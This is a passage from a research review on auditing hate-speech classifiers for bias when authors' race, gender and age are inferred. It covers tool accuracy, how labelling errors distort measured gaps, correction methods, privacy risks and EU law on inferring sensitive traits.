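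Tags can also be accurate and still treat groups differently. *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) examined photos of members of the US Congress and pictures they had posted on Twitter. *New publication shows gender bias in image recognition systems*, a summary from the German social science institute GESIS, reports that images of women got three times as many tags about physical appearance as images of men. Biometric Update gives an example from Google's tagger, which described Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard as a smiling "television presenter" with black hair, and Senator Steve Daines as an "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson". A tag such as "black hair" may be correct, and the bias then lies in which true descriptions the tagger chooses.

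According to Biometric Update, Google's tagger failed to recognise women in 74% of the images that showed them and men in 55%. It rarely tagged a woman or a man who wasn't there. An auditor who relied on the tags would get mostly correct labels, but for only 26% of the women and 45% of the men. If the auditor left out everyone without a tag, a sample with equal numbers of women and men would become 37% women.

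Backgrounds can also cause errors. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a test that placed people in front of gender-stereotyped backgrounds. Three of the five taggers became worse at inferring gender when a background was added. Profile photos nearly always have a background, so tests on plain portraits probably overstate how accurate these tools are on profile photos.

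### Labelling a face and matching a face

The best-known figures on racial bias in face software come from identity matching, which compares photos to decide whether they show the same person, as when a phone unlocks or the police search a database of mugshots. A hate speech audit needs only attribute labelling, which takes one photo and returns a description such as "female, 34".

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of face-matching software, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. According to the agency's statement, reposted in infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, when the software compared two photos, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false positive here means that the software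 mistook two different people for the same person. This is a different error from getting someone's race or gender wrong, so an auditor can't use these ratios to correct demographic labels.

In the NIST study, some algorithms developed in Asian countries showed no dramatic difference between Asian and white faces. NIST didn't investigate why, but the study's lead author, Patrick Grother, suggested that more diverse training data might produce fairer results.

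NIST has also studied gender labelling. Buolamwini and Gebru cite its 2015 report, in which nine algorithms were 1.8% to 12.5% less accurate on women's faces than on men's. This difference is much smaller than the factors of 10 to 100 in the matching study, but it is the relevant one for an author audit.

### What balanced training data improved

*FairFace* tests more directly whether training data causes these gaps. The paper collected 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo site Flickr, and kept adding photos from different countries so that white people wouldn't dominate. At least two of three crowd workers had to agree on each person's race, gender and age group. The paper then trained the same kind of neural network on FairFace and on three older collections, and tested each version on new photos from Twitter, news outlets and protests.

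The table shows the accuracy of the gender labels. The last column averages over men and women of seven races.

| Training data | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | All 14 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 96.7% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| UTKFace | 92.6% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| LFWA+ | 94.6% | 68.0% | 97.4% | 43.2% | 76.6% |
| CelebA | 82.9% | 95.8% | 81.9% | 91.9% | 86.6% |

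The network trained on LFWA+, a collection of mostly white faces, reproduced the pattern in *Gender Shades*. It was almost always right about Black men but was right less than half the time about Black women. The network trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrities that contains more women than men, instead classified many men as female. FairFace's accuracy still varied by group, but its lowest, 87.3% for East Asian men, was far higher than the lowest for any of the other three.

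A network trained on only 9,000 FairFace images labelled gender more accurately on average than the one trained on CelebA's 200,000, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Race labels improved much less evenly. The next table shows how often the FairFace network agreed with crowd workers about race.

| Group | Twitter photos | Average of the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| White | 89.9% | 92.8% |
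| Middle Eastern | 74.3% | 74.2% |
| East Asian | 70.5% | 76.4% |
| Black | 69.5% | 81.5% |
| Indian | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 46.5% | 37.6% |
| Latino | 30.5% | 24.7% |

The claim in the paper's summary that accuracy was consistent between race and gender groups is fair for the gender labels, but not for these figures. Latinos made up a reasonable share of the training data, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole problem. Latino people vary widely in appearance, and neither software nor crowd workers can see a person's family history. Age also remained difficult. The network chose the right age group for 53.6% of people on average, and for only 42.7% of those aged 30 to 49.

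### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Face++ and Amazon still return gender labels, but nobody seems to have published a 2025 or 2026 test of them that separates darker-skinned women from other groups. The latest comparable figures in this line of work are the 4.1% and 31.37% from August 2018. Both companies may have changed their software many times since. An auditor who wants to use either service would first have to test it on a balanced set of faces.

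Researchers have measured open classifiers more recently, often so they could use them to count the people in AI-generated pictures. Their figures for the FairFace classifier look better than the ones above, mainly because the tests were easier. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports accuracies of 97% for gender and 90% for race on the Chicago Face Database, where the photos have plain backgrounds and everyone wears the same T-shirt. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested FairFace on generated faces and got 99.7% for gender and 95.7% for race. DeepFace, another open tool, scored 93% for gender and 88% for race.

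The generated faces probably looked more typical of their supposed race than real people do, because an image model produced them from a racial label. The study also left out Middle Eastern and Latino people because earlier studies had found that classifiers often confused them with other groups, so an auditor whose sample includes Latino authors can't rely on the result for reassurance.

A similar simplification affects a figure that researchers still repeat. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), which used FairFace to label people in a huge image collection, cites FairFace's race accuracy as 93.7% for white people and 75.4% for non-white people. The 75.4% figure comes from the FairFace paper's comparison with UTKFace, which merged or left out some groups to match UTKFace's categories, so it doesn't show how poorly the classifier recognised Latinos.

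Vision-language models add new kinds of error. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) used FairFace photos to test diffusion models, which refine many words of an answer together, and models that write one word at a time. The diffusion models' accuracy was close to zero for some races because they assigned nearly everyone in those groups to other races. Refusals and garbled answers don't explain the result, since all 1,988 answers in each run named a valid race. The models that write word by word did consistently better on race.

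*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer current, and three small open models. It used 120 samples per group, with photos taken from two versions of Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of people from different backgrounds. The table shows the accuracy of the gender labels.

| Model | Women, version 1 | Men, version 1 | Women, version 2 | Men, version 2 |
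|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 3n | 99.2% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 94.2% | 97.5% | 93.8% | 96.2% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 93.3% | 97.5% | 55.0% | 42.5% |

Most of the gaps between women and men are small. Gemini's 5-point gap on version 1 came from seven mislabelled women and one mislabelled man, and on version 2 it did slightly better on women. Phi-4's results are more worrying, because it labelled 95% of the people correctly in one version and did no better than guessing on the other. A good published score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will work on an auditor's own photos.

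Age estimates were more accurate for some age groups than others. Elobaid counted an answer as correct if it was within five years. In version 1, Gemini was correct for 40.2% of people aged 70 and over, Gemma for 31.7%, Phi-4 for 12.5% and Qwen for 8.3%. In version 2, Gemini was correct for 88.3% of people aged 18 to 29 but only 40.0% of those in their thirties. An audit that compared age groups could therefore have fairly reliable labels for one group and mostly wrong labels for another.

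Elobaid also asked the models for each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale. Qwen answered "type 3" for almost everyone. Gemini came within one type for at least 84% of people with the two darkest types. But the study reports gender accuracy separately for women and men without breaking it down by skin type, so it can't show whether these models still get gender wrong most often for darker-skinned women.

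## How do wrong labels distort the measured bias?

Labelling errors usually make the gap between two groups look smaller than it is. But if the errors are related to which posts the classifier flags, they can exaggerate a gap, reverse it or create one where none exists.

### Why errors unrelated to flagging shrink a gap

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of Black authors' harmless posts and 10% of white authors', a true gap of 10 percentage points. An audit covers 1,000 harmless posts, 200 of them by Black authors. The labelling tool correctly labels 80% of the posts by Black authors (its sensitivity) and 90% of those by white authors (its specificity). Within each true group, its mistakes have nothing to do with which posts the classifier flags. (The figures in this and the other worked examples are invented.)

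| Inferred label | Posts by Black authors | Posts by white authors | Wrongly flagged | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 160 | 80 | 32 + 8 = 40 | 16.7% |
| White | 40 | 720 | 8 + 72 = 80 | 10.5% |

The tool labels 88% of the posts correctly, but the measured gap of 6.1 points is still almost 40% smaller than the true gap because each inferred group contains some members of the other.

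The general result follows from writing each measured false positive rate as a mixture of the true rates for Black and white authors, F_B and F_W. PPV is the share of harmless posts labelled Black that are by Black authors, and NPV is the share of those labelled white that are by white authors.

measured rate for "Black" = PPV × F_B + (1 − PPV) × F_W

measured rate for "white" = (1 − NPV) × F_B + NPV × F_W

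Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (F_B − F_W)

In the example, PPV is 160/240, or 0.667, and NPV is 720/760, or 0.947, so the gap shrinks to 0.614 of its true size. Perfect labels would leave the gap unchanged, and random labels would reduce it to zero. Chasalow and colleagues derive the same result for when an analyst assigns each person to their most likely race. They assume that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area.

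How much the measured gap shrinks depends on the size of the groups as well as on the tool. If Black authors wrote half of the harmless posts, the same tool would shrink the 10-point gap to 7.1 points. If they wrote 5%, the gap would shrink to 2.8 points, because most of the posts labelled Black would be by white authors.

Gaps for different attributes are therefore hard to compare. In the English data that Huang and colleagues labelled, the two groups for each attribute were about the same size. If the tool also mislabelled both groups at the same rate, PPV and NPV would both equal its accuracy. The table applies the formula to the results for Huang and colleagues' logistic regression.

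| Attribute | Measured gap in FPR | Accuracy of labels | Implied true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 10.4 points | 86% | 14.4 points |
| Race | 5.6 points | 90% | 7.0 points |
| Gender | 5.6 points | 94% | 6.4 points |

The implied gaps are rough because the accuracy figures come from crowd workers' judgments of only 50 authors. Sampling error in the accuracy of the race labels alone could put the implied gap anywhere from about 6 to 10 points.

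Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, proved a similar result for advertising. In the audits they studied, an auditor runs two ads for the same audience at the same time and checks whether one reaches a smaller share of Black people. If the platform treats the ads alike, the audit correctly finds no skew even when some race labels are wrong. If the platform shows one ad to fewer Black people, wrong labels always make the skew look smaller than it is. The researchers had expected that errors could also exaggerate it.

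The researchers labelled 100,000 North Carolina voters with BISG, which combines surname and address. About half of the people it labelled Black were not Black, and 14% of those it labelled white were Black. At those error rates, if an ad's true audience was 40% Black instead of 50%, the researchers' formulas would give a measured skew of about 3 points instead of 10. But the proof assumes that the platform responds to people's true race, so it treats Black people the same whether or not BISG labels them correctly.

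With more than two groups, the measured gap between two of them can grow even if labeling errors are unrelated to flagging. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that each inferred group's result is a weighted mixture of the true groups' results. Suppose the true false positive rates are 15% for Black authors, 10% for white authors and 5% for Latino authors. If a tool labels Black authors perfectly but a fifth of the posts it attributes to white authors are by Latino authors, the measured rate for white authors falls to 9%. The gap between Black and white authors then appears to be 6 percentage points instead of 5.

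### When errors depend on what the classifier flags

Labelling error is differential when it is related to whether the classifier flags the post, even among people of the same true group. Dialect labels are the clearest case. Suppose again that Black authors wrote 200 of 1,000 harmless posts, half of them in African American English (AAE). The classifier wrongly flags 40% of the AAE posts and 10% of the others. The FPR is therefore 25% for Black authors and 10% for white authors, a true gap of 15 points.

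A proxy that finds only the AAE posts puts 100 posts in the "Black" group, with an FPR of 40%. The other 900 have an FPR of 10%, so the measured gap is 30 points, twice the true one. Every "Black" label is correct, and the proxy labels 90% of all posts correctly. The formula would predict a measured gap of 13.3 points, because it assumes that the posts by Black authors that the proxy misses have the same FPR as the ones it finds.

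*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in lending. In its example, a high-income neighborhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a low-income neighborhood has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the first neighborhood and nobody in the second, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. An auditor who assigns all residents to their neighborhood's larger group gets rates of 100% and 0%, and so measures a gap of 100 points instead of 40.

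In a second example, the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighborhood. It approves 80% of disadvantaged applicants and 70% of advantaged applicants in the high-income area, compared with 30% and 20% respectively in the low-income area. The disadvantaged group's overall approval rate is still 10 points lower, because most of its members live in the low-income area. Labelling applicants by neighborhood increases the measured gap to 46 points.

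Xin and colleagues found such errors in real data linking North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes. BISG's errors varied with an area's racial mix and economic conditions, and they were still correlated with premiums after the researchers controlled for other factors. Using BISG instead of self-reported race could therefore make a disparity look smaller or larger.

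Using names or photos removes the most direct link between the label and the flag, but the two may still be connected. The best name tool that Lockhart and colleagues tested labelled Black scholars correctly more often if a parent had a PhD, and family background may also affect how people write. In an extreme case, a name tool might correctly label only the Black authors who don't write in AAE. With the figures from the dialect example, posts labelled Black would have an FPR of 10%. Posts labelled white would include all the AAE posts and have an FPR of 13.3%. The audit would report a 3.3-point gap against white authors, when the true gap is 15 points against Black authors.

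### Errors that depend on both race and gender

An intersectional audit compares combinations of groups, such as Black women and white men. It can give wrong results when a tool makes most of its mistakes on one combination, as Face++ did in 2017 when it labelled about a third of darker-skinned women as male.

Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each wrote 100 harmless posts. The classifier wrongly flags 30% of the Black women's posts and 10% of everyone else's. The labelling tool identifies everyone's race correctly but assigns 30 of the Black women's posts to male authors. The "Black men" group now has 130 posts, of which 10 + 9 = 19 are wrongly flagged, an FPR of 14.6%. The auditor would conclude that the classifier is biased against Black men as well as Black women, although it wrongly flags Black men's and white men's posts at the same rate. The auditor could not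 detect this error from the tool's overall accuracy on gender, which is 92.5%.

Such errors can also make equal biases look unequal. If the true rates were 20% for women and 10% for men among both Black and white authors, the measured gender gap would be 10 points for white authors but 7.7 points for Black authors.

*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows mathematically that replacing probabilities with a single label can distort some comparisons between groups far more than others. An auditor therefore can't correct an intersectional audit by enlarging every gap by the same amount.

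### What happens when authors have no label

Dropping unlabelled authors changes the population under study, even if every remaining label is correct. Suppose a photo tool can label authors for 30% of the harmless posts in each group, and the gap among those posts is 4 points. The overall gap is then 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × the gap among the unlabelled posts. It would be 1.2 points if the classifier treated unlabelled authors in both groups equally, and 11.7 points if the gap among the unlabelled posts were 15 points.

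Auditors often leave people unlabeled by requiring a high probability before they assign a label. Chen and colleagues tested this on about 17 million American mortgage applications, using the racial mix of each applicant's neighborhood as the proxy for race. Raising the required probability from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. It also tended to make the labels overstate the racial gap in approvals by more. Black applicants were labeled "Black" only in heavily Black neighborhoods, where Black applicants had lower approval rates than elsewhere, so the stricter rule selected applicants who were less typical of their group.

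Imana and colleagues found the opposite when they simulated ad audits: a higher cutoff made skew easier to detect. Their simulations assumed that the platform treated all Black people alike, so removing some of them changed the sample's size but not its rate. Chen and colleagues' data come from real decisions and are a better guide to what can go wrong, although a neighborhood probably affects a loan application more than a surname affects a post.

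An auditor can partly check for this problem by calculating the false positive rate for unlabelled authors, which doesn't require knowing their race. A rate very different from that of the labelled authors suggests that the results may not apply to everyone. A similar rate is only mildly reassuring, because the gap between racial groups could still be different among unlabelled authors.

### Does a gap between imperfect groups still prove bias?

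Huang and colleagues defended guessing authors' demographics by arguing that a gap between inferred groups shows bias along some grouping, even a misnamed one. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of young authors' harmless posts and 10% of older authors'. If Black and white authors are equally likely to be young, there is no racial gap. But if a photo tool labelled all young authors Black and all older authors white, an audit would report the 10-point age gap as a racial gap.

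Huang and colleagues' claim would still be true, since the classifier does treat two groups differently. But those groups would be young and old people, so retraining the classifier to treat Black and white authors alike wouldn't help. On its own, a measured gap that is too large to be chance proves only that the classifier makes more mistakes on posts from one labeled group than from the other.

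The argument is much stronger if the errors are unrelated to flagging. In that case, with two groups and a tool that does better than chance, a measured gap that isn't sampling noise means there is a true gap in the same direction that is at least as large. Huang and colleagues didn't show that their errors were unrelated to flagging, and they acknowledged that label errors might be unevenly distributed.

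Finding no gap is much weaker evidence than finding one. If label errors shrink a gap to 61% of its true size, detecting it takes about 2.7 times as many posts. If they shrink it to 28%, detecting it takes about 12 times as many. An audit that can detect only measured gaps above 3 points could therefore miss a true gap of almost 5 points when errors shrink gaps to 61%. An auditor who finds no gap should report how large a true gap the audit could have missed. More data won't help if differential errors cancel the gap, or if a merged group such as "non-white" combines people with high and low error rates.

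### Hard labels or probabilities?

A hard label keeps only an author's likeliest group. Chen and colleagues analyse the alternative of using the probabilities as weights:

weighted FPR for a group = (sum of the probabilities for wrongly flagged posts) / (sum of the probabilities for all harmless posts)

Weighting authors by their probability of belonging to each race provably gives the right answer in large samples if the probabilities are correct and if, among authors with the same proxy value, race is unrelated to the outcome. For surnames, the second condition means that the classifier must flag Black and white people with the same surname equally often. If it flags Black people more often, the weighted estimate understates the gap between the two groups.

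Kurbucz analyses another way to use probabilities, by fitting a line to show how the flagging rate changes as the probability of group membership rises from 0 to 1. This recovers the true gap under nearly the opposite condition, that the probability is unrelated to flagging within each true group.

The table applies all three methods to the first example and to the dialect example. In the first example, the probability that the author is Black is 66.7% for posts labelled Black and 5.3% for posts labelled white. In the dialect example, it is 100% for AAE posts and 11.1% for the others.

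| Example | True gap | Hard labels | Weights | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to flagging | 10.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| Flagging depends only on dialect | 15.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 33.8 |

No method is right in both examples, even though the probabilities are correct in both. Weights do even worse than hard labels in the first example but are exactly right in the second, because there the classifier treats Black and white authors who use the same dialect alike.

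That result suggests a way around the circularity of labelling authors by their posts. Chen and colleagues note that their condition holds if an algorithm's decision uses only information that the proxy also uses. A classifier whose only input is the post therefore meets the condition if the race probability is based on the whole post. But correct probabilities are hard to get for every kind of harmless post, and the usual dialect scores don't provide them.

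In Chen and colleagues' mortgage data, hard labels overstated the racial gaps and probability weights understated them. Probabilities are more clearly better for counting people. When Chasalow and colleagues applied BISG to Florida voters, hard labels overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4.

Hard labels can also make a wrong estimate look precise. In Kurbucz's main simulation, the confidence interval from hard labels was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time.

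### Correcting the gap with a validation sample

The auditor can correct this distortion most directly by asking a random sample of the authors for their race and comparing their answers with the inferred labels. If the labeling errors are unrelated to flagging, the auditor can estimate PPV and NPV from the sample and divide the measured gap by PPV + NPV − 1. In the first example, dividing the measured gap of 6.1 points by 0.614 gives the true gap of 10 points.

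The sample has to come from the audit's own harmless posts, because PPV and NPV depend on the relative sizes of the groups. An auditor who took PPV and NPV from a test with equal numbers of Black and white authors would get a corrected gap of 8.7 points. Even with the right sample, checking 100 posts with each label would give the corrected gap a range of about 8.5 to 12 points from sampling error in PPV and NPV alone.

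If the errors are differential, dividing by the formula makes the estimate less accurate. In the dialect example, it would raise the measured gap from 30 points to 33.8. The auditor should therefore compare the FPRs of correctly and incorrectly labelled authors within each true group. If they differ, the auditor can calculate the sample's gap twice, once with the inferred labels and once with the authors' own answers, and subtract the difference from the gap measured across all posts. If the sample's two gaps were 29 and 14 points, the auditor would subtract 15 points from a measured gap of 30, leaving 15. This method also works for differential errors, provided that the people who answer are typical of the authors in the audit.

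Precision is a bigger problem for this method. With 200 harmless posts by Black authors and 800 by white authors, a gap calculated from the answers alone would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The inferred labels reduce that margin only if they closely match the true groups.

Imana and colleagues designed a correction for auditors who see only totals. It uses a tool's error rates, measured on people whose race is known, to calculate the skew that would produce the observed totals, then adjusts the counts of Black and white viewers. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the uncorrected test missed moderate skews that the corrected test detected.

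Those simulations are weak evidence that the method would work on a real platform, because they used the same assumptions as the correction. They also fixed the labelling errors at their expected rates. In practice, enlarging a small measured skew also enlarges its random noise, so a significance test that treats the corrected counts as ordinary data could give a significant result when there is no skew.

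### Using surnames without assigning labels

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) introduces BIRDiE, a method that needs no validation sample. It compares people with different surnames. Suppose that within one area, 20% of the people with one surname are Black, and the classifier wrongly flags 12% of the harmless posts by everyone with that surname. For another surname, the figures are 60% and 16%. The FPR rises by 4 points as the Black share rises by 40 points. Extending this line gives an FPR of 10% for a surname that only white people have and 20% for one that only Black people have. BIRDiE applies this idea in a statistical model that combines many surnames and areas.

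The method assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, surname is unrelated to the outcome. The assumption fails if a decision-maker discriminates by name, but a classifier given only the post doesn't have the author's name. Broad racial categories are more likely to cause a problem. For example, Indian and Chinese Americans both count as Asian but have different surnames and may write about different things.

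McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 points. The most popular existing method based on BISG gave an estimate of 24.1 points. BIRDiE gave 48.5, an error about 80% smaller. BIRDiE can also use the race probabilities that Chasalow and colleagues derive from lists of surnames. Social media auditors would find BIRDiE harder to use because they rarely have addresses or reliable surnames.

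### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Without a validation sample or a strong assumption, an auditor can still work out which gaps are possible. In the first example, the auditor sees 40 wrong flags among 240 posts labelled Black and 80 among 760 labelled white. Even if the auditor knows that Black authors wrote 160 of the first group and 40 of the second, the data don't show whose posts the classifier flagged. Black authors could have written none of the 120 wrongly flagged posts or as many as 80. The true gap could be anywhere from 15 points against white authors to 35 points against Black authors.

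A more accurate proxy narrows the range of possible gaps. If the tool correctly labelled 98% of the posts by Black authors and 99% of those by white authors, the true gap would have to be between 5 and 12.5 points against Black authors. The audit could then prove that a gap exists without assuming anything about how the labelling errors relate to flagging.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that proxies alone generally can't determine such gaps, and they show how to calculate the narrowest possible range. The range may be wider for false positive rates than in these examples, because census records give the racial mix of people with a surname but not of those who wrote harmless posts. Mild assumptions can narrow the range, and the paper argues that a wide range is a useful warning against relying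 on a single figure.

Sensitivity analysis is a middle option between reporting a single estimate and reporting the full range of possible gaps. The auditor varies an uncertain assumption and recalculates the gap. The table does this for the first example, keeping the measured rates fixed and assuming that errors in labeling white authors are unrelated to flagging.

| FPR of correctly labelled Black authors, compared with mislabelled ones | True gap |
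|---|---|
| Half as high | 15.9 points |
| The same | 10.0 points |
| Twice as high | 7.2 points |
| Mislabelled authors have no wrong flags | 4.4 points |

The gap never reaches zero, so differential error among Black authors alone couldn't have produced the measured gap. Labelling errors could account for the whole gap only if the white authors whom the tool labelled Black also had an unusually high false positive rate.

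Kurbucz offers a similar check for probabilities that may be slightly wrong. It gives the maximum resulting bias, and this maximum grows as the probabilities become more alike from person to person. Surname probabilities for Black Americans are vulnerable because so few surnames are distinctive. Even a modest error in them could cause a bias larger than the gap an auditor is trying to measure.

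## What are the risks to the people being labelled, and what does the law allow?

Labelling authors can harm them even when every label is correct, and publishing only group totals removes only some of the risks. EU law treats inferred race as sensitive data, and since February 2025 has banned some uses of software that infers race from faces. A university in the EU would face much less legal difficulty labelling profile photos by gender and age than by race.

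### Harms from wrong labels and from correct ones

Misgendering someone means treating them as a gender they are not. Gautam and colleagues list psychological harm and damage to people's dignity and autonomy among its effects. Wrong race labels can do similar harm. These harms fall mostly on the people whom tools most often mislabel, such as trans men and, with tools that infer race from names, Black Americans. Mislabelling can harm people even if they never see their label. For example, name-based studies of academia have undercounted the work of Black researchers.

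A tool that has no label for a group erases that group, even if it labels everyone else correctly. For example, a non-binary author has no correct label in a system that offers only "male" and "female". The race models that Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained leave out Pacific Islanders and allow only one group per person, so someone with a Black parent and an Asian parent can't get an accurate label. An audit can't detect bias against a group it has no label for.

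Exposure does the most harm when the label is correct. Suppose a Black woman posts about politics under a pseudonym and never mentions her race. A dataset that labels her Black reveals what she chose not to state. Gautam and colleagues warn that labelling members of persecuted ethnic or religious groups can threaten their safety. A wrong label can also endanger someone if the persecutor believes it.

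Labels and models can outlast the audit they were made for. Wood-Doughty and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could try to track or harass minorities with their predictions. Correct labels make such targeting more effective, while wrong ones direct it at other people. The researchers released their tools anyway, arguing that platform moderators could use them against automated harassment and that harassment of these groups is already widespread. But that protection depends on platforms choosing to use the tools this way. And although harassers don't need the tools, software that finds targets automatically could still make harassment easier.

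Reusing demographic labels can harm people even when no one intends it. In 2012, two researchers published data labelling people who had written papers on language technology as male or female, and later studies kept using the labels. According to Gautam and colleagues, the labels misgender some of these scientists, and the data list some under names they no longer use. It is left to the scientists to get these errors corrected.

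Sending photos to an outside company is a risk regardless of what label, if any, it returns. The company receives pictures of people who never agreed to this, including friends and children in the author's photo. Huang and colleagues sent photos to two companies, Face++ and a crowdsourcing website. They anonymised the profiles they gave the crowd workers, but people can still be recognised by their faces after their names are removed.

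### Should auditors infer race or gender at all?

Some critics think researchers should avoid or abandon demographic inference. In 2017, Brian Larson advised language researchers to use gender as a variable only when they need it and to explain how they assigned it. Os Keyes argued in 2018 that gender recognition software treats gender as binary and fixed, and so fails trans people by design. In 2020, the linguist Rachael Tatman refused to build systems that infer demographic traits.

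One objection to inferring people's demographics is that the tools make errors, though better tools could make fewer. Another is that if people have the right to say who they are, a stranger shouldn't use software to decide for them, however accurate it is. A third is that a tool built for a good purpose can also be used for bad ones.

The main argument for inferring demographics is that discrimination goes unmeasured without group labels, as Andrus and colleagues found in interviews with technology workers. Facebook's internal study of Instagram account removals was possible only because the researchers guessed users' race. If researchers neither infer users' demographics nor ask for them, that caution harms the people whose posts a classifier wrongly removes.

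Publishing only totals addresses some objections to guessing people's demographics, because individual labels aren't published and nobody uses them to decide how to treat someone. But the auditor still assigns people identities without asking them, the labels still leave out some groups, and any outside company used still receives the photos. Totals can also reveal individuals when groups are small. In Huang and colleagues' Polish data, only about nine of the 86 authors were labelled "non-white". A reader who knew which accounts were in the data could probably work out who most of those nine were.

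The argument for guessing also partly holds. Comparing false positive rates requires only totals for each group, so an auditor can delete the individual labels afterwards. But guessing helps only if the labels are good enough to measure the gap between groups. A tool with two gender labels can't measure how a classifier treats non-binary authors, so the need to measure discrimination against them can't justify using it. Surnames alone are almost as unhelpful for measuring how a classifier treats Black Twitter users.

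This makes guessing authors' demographics easier to defend when comparing men and women than in many other comparisons. Guessing is also easier to defend when someone will act on the result, which no one reportedly did in the Instagram case.

### How researchers have tried to protect people

American universities have institutional review boards, which check research on people for ethical problems. Wood-Doughty and colleagues report that these boards have exempted passive monitoring of social media from the usual rules because the data are public. The researchers' own public health work received an exemption. Ethics review can therefore leave open whether the labels are justified, and the researchers note that many users may not realise how scientists use their posts.

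The researchers also require anyone who wants their data or trained models to get approval from an ethics board and accept a data use agreement. The agreement allows analysis of populations but not of individual users, and it forbids targeting people by race or ethnicity. It binds only the people who accept it. The researchers published their code without this restriction and designed their method so that others could repeat it on new profiles. The agreement therefore does more to protect the existing data and models than to prevent someone from building a similar model.

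Huang and colleagues planned to publish the tweets with the inferred labels but without the account numbers, photos, coordinates or other profile information. They also replaced links, usernames and hashtags in the tweets with generic markers. This makes it harder to see at a glance who wrote a tweet, but it leaves most of the wording intact.

### Can someone trace a published tweet to its author?

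A reader can often trace a tweet in that corpus to its author by pasting a distinctive phrase into a search engine or the platform's own search, if the tweet is still public. The English tweets average about 20 words and symbols, and few people will have written the same 20 in the same order. Very short tweets, and those that consisted mostly of links and hashtags, are harder to trace.

Deleting a tweet helps but isn't reliable protection, because the corpus reuses older datasets and other researchers may have kept copies with the original text and account details. They could match the wording against those copies without searching the live site. One match can also expose an author's other tweets if the files show which tweets came from the same account.

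Huang and colleagues also hashed the account and tweet numbers, replacing each with a code that nobody can directly reverse. If the codes are in the published files, an attacker could hash every possible account number and look for matches. Older Twitter account numbers have at most ten digits, so there are no more than ten billion to try, which is feasible on ordinary hardware. Combining each number with a secret key before hashing would prevent this, but Huang and colleagues don't report whether they did so.

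Tracing a published tweet to its account would link that account to a guessed race, gender and age, and to a judgment that its owner wrote hate speech, any of which could be wrong. Publishing error counts without the text would avoid most of this risk, but other researchers would then be unable to test new classifiers on the same tweets.

### Sensitive data under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 bans processing "special categories" of data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on the list, but an auditor still needs a legal basis for processing them.

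A guess about an author's race can count as sensitive data under EU law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites a ruling against Meta in which the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR covers processing that can reveal such information, whether or not the information is correct. An auditor therefore can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that a tool often gets race wrong, or by using names or dialect instead of photos.

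Asking thousands of strangers for explicit consent is rarely practical. A university would more likely rely on the exception for scientific research, which requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as collecting no more data than necessary. Another exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public". It applies much more clearly to someone who writes "Black engineer" in a profile than to someone who only posts a selfie, because the second person hasn't stated a race.

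These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed separate amendments to the GDPR, which still had to go through the legislative process in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

### The ban on inferring race from faces

The EU's AI Act also bans some inference of personal traits from photos, but not from names or posts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of Article 5(1)(g), which prohibits marketing or using a "biometric categorisation system" that sorts individual people by their biometric data to infer any of several sensitive traits, including race, religion, political views and sexual orientation. Gender and age aren't on the list. The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose penalties since August 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #28*, 2025).

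An auditor might argue that publishing only totals avoids the ban, because the ban applies only to systems that categorise individuals. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists categorising a whole group "without looking at the individual" as an example of what remains legal. The Future of Privacy Forum also says the ban doesn't cover software that estimates a group's ethnic make-up without singling anyone out.

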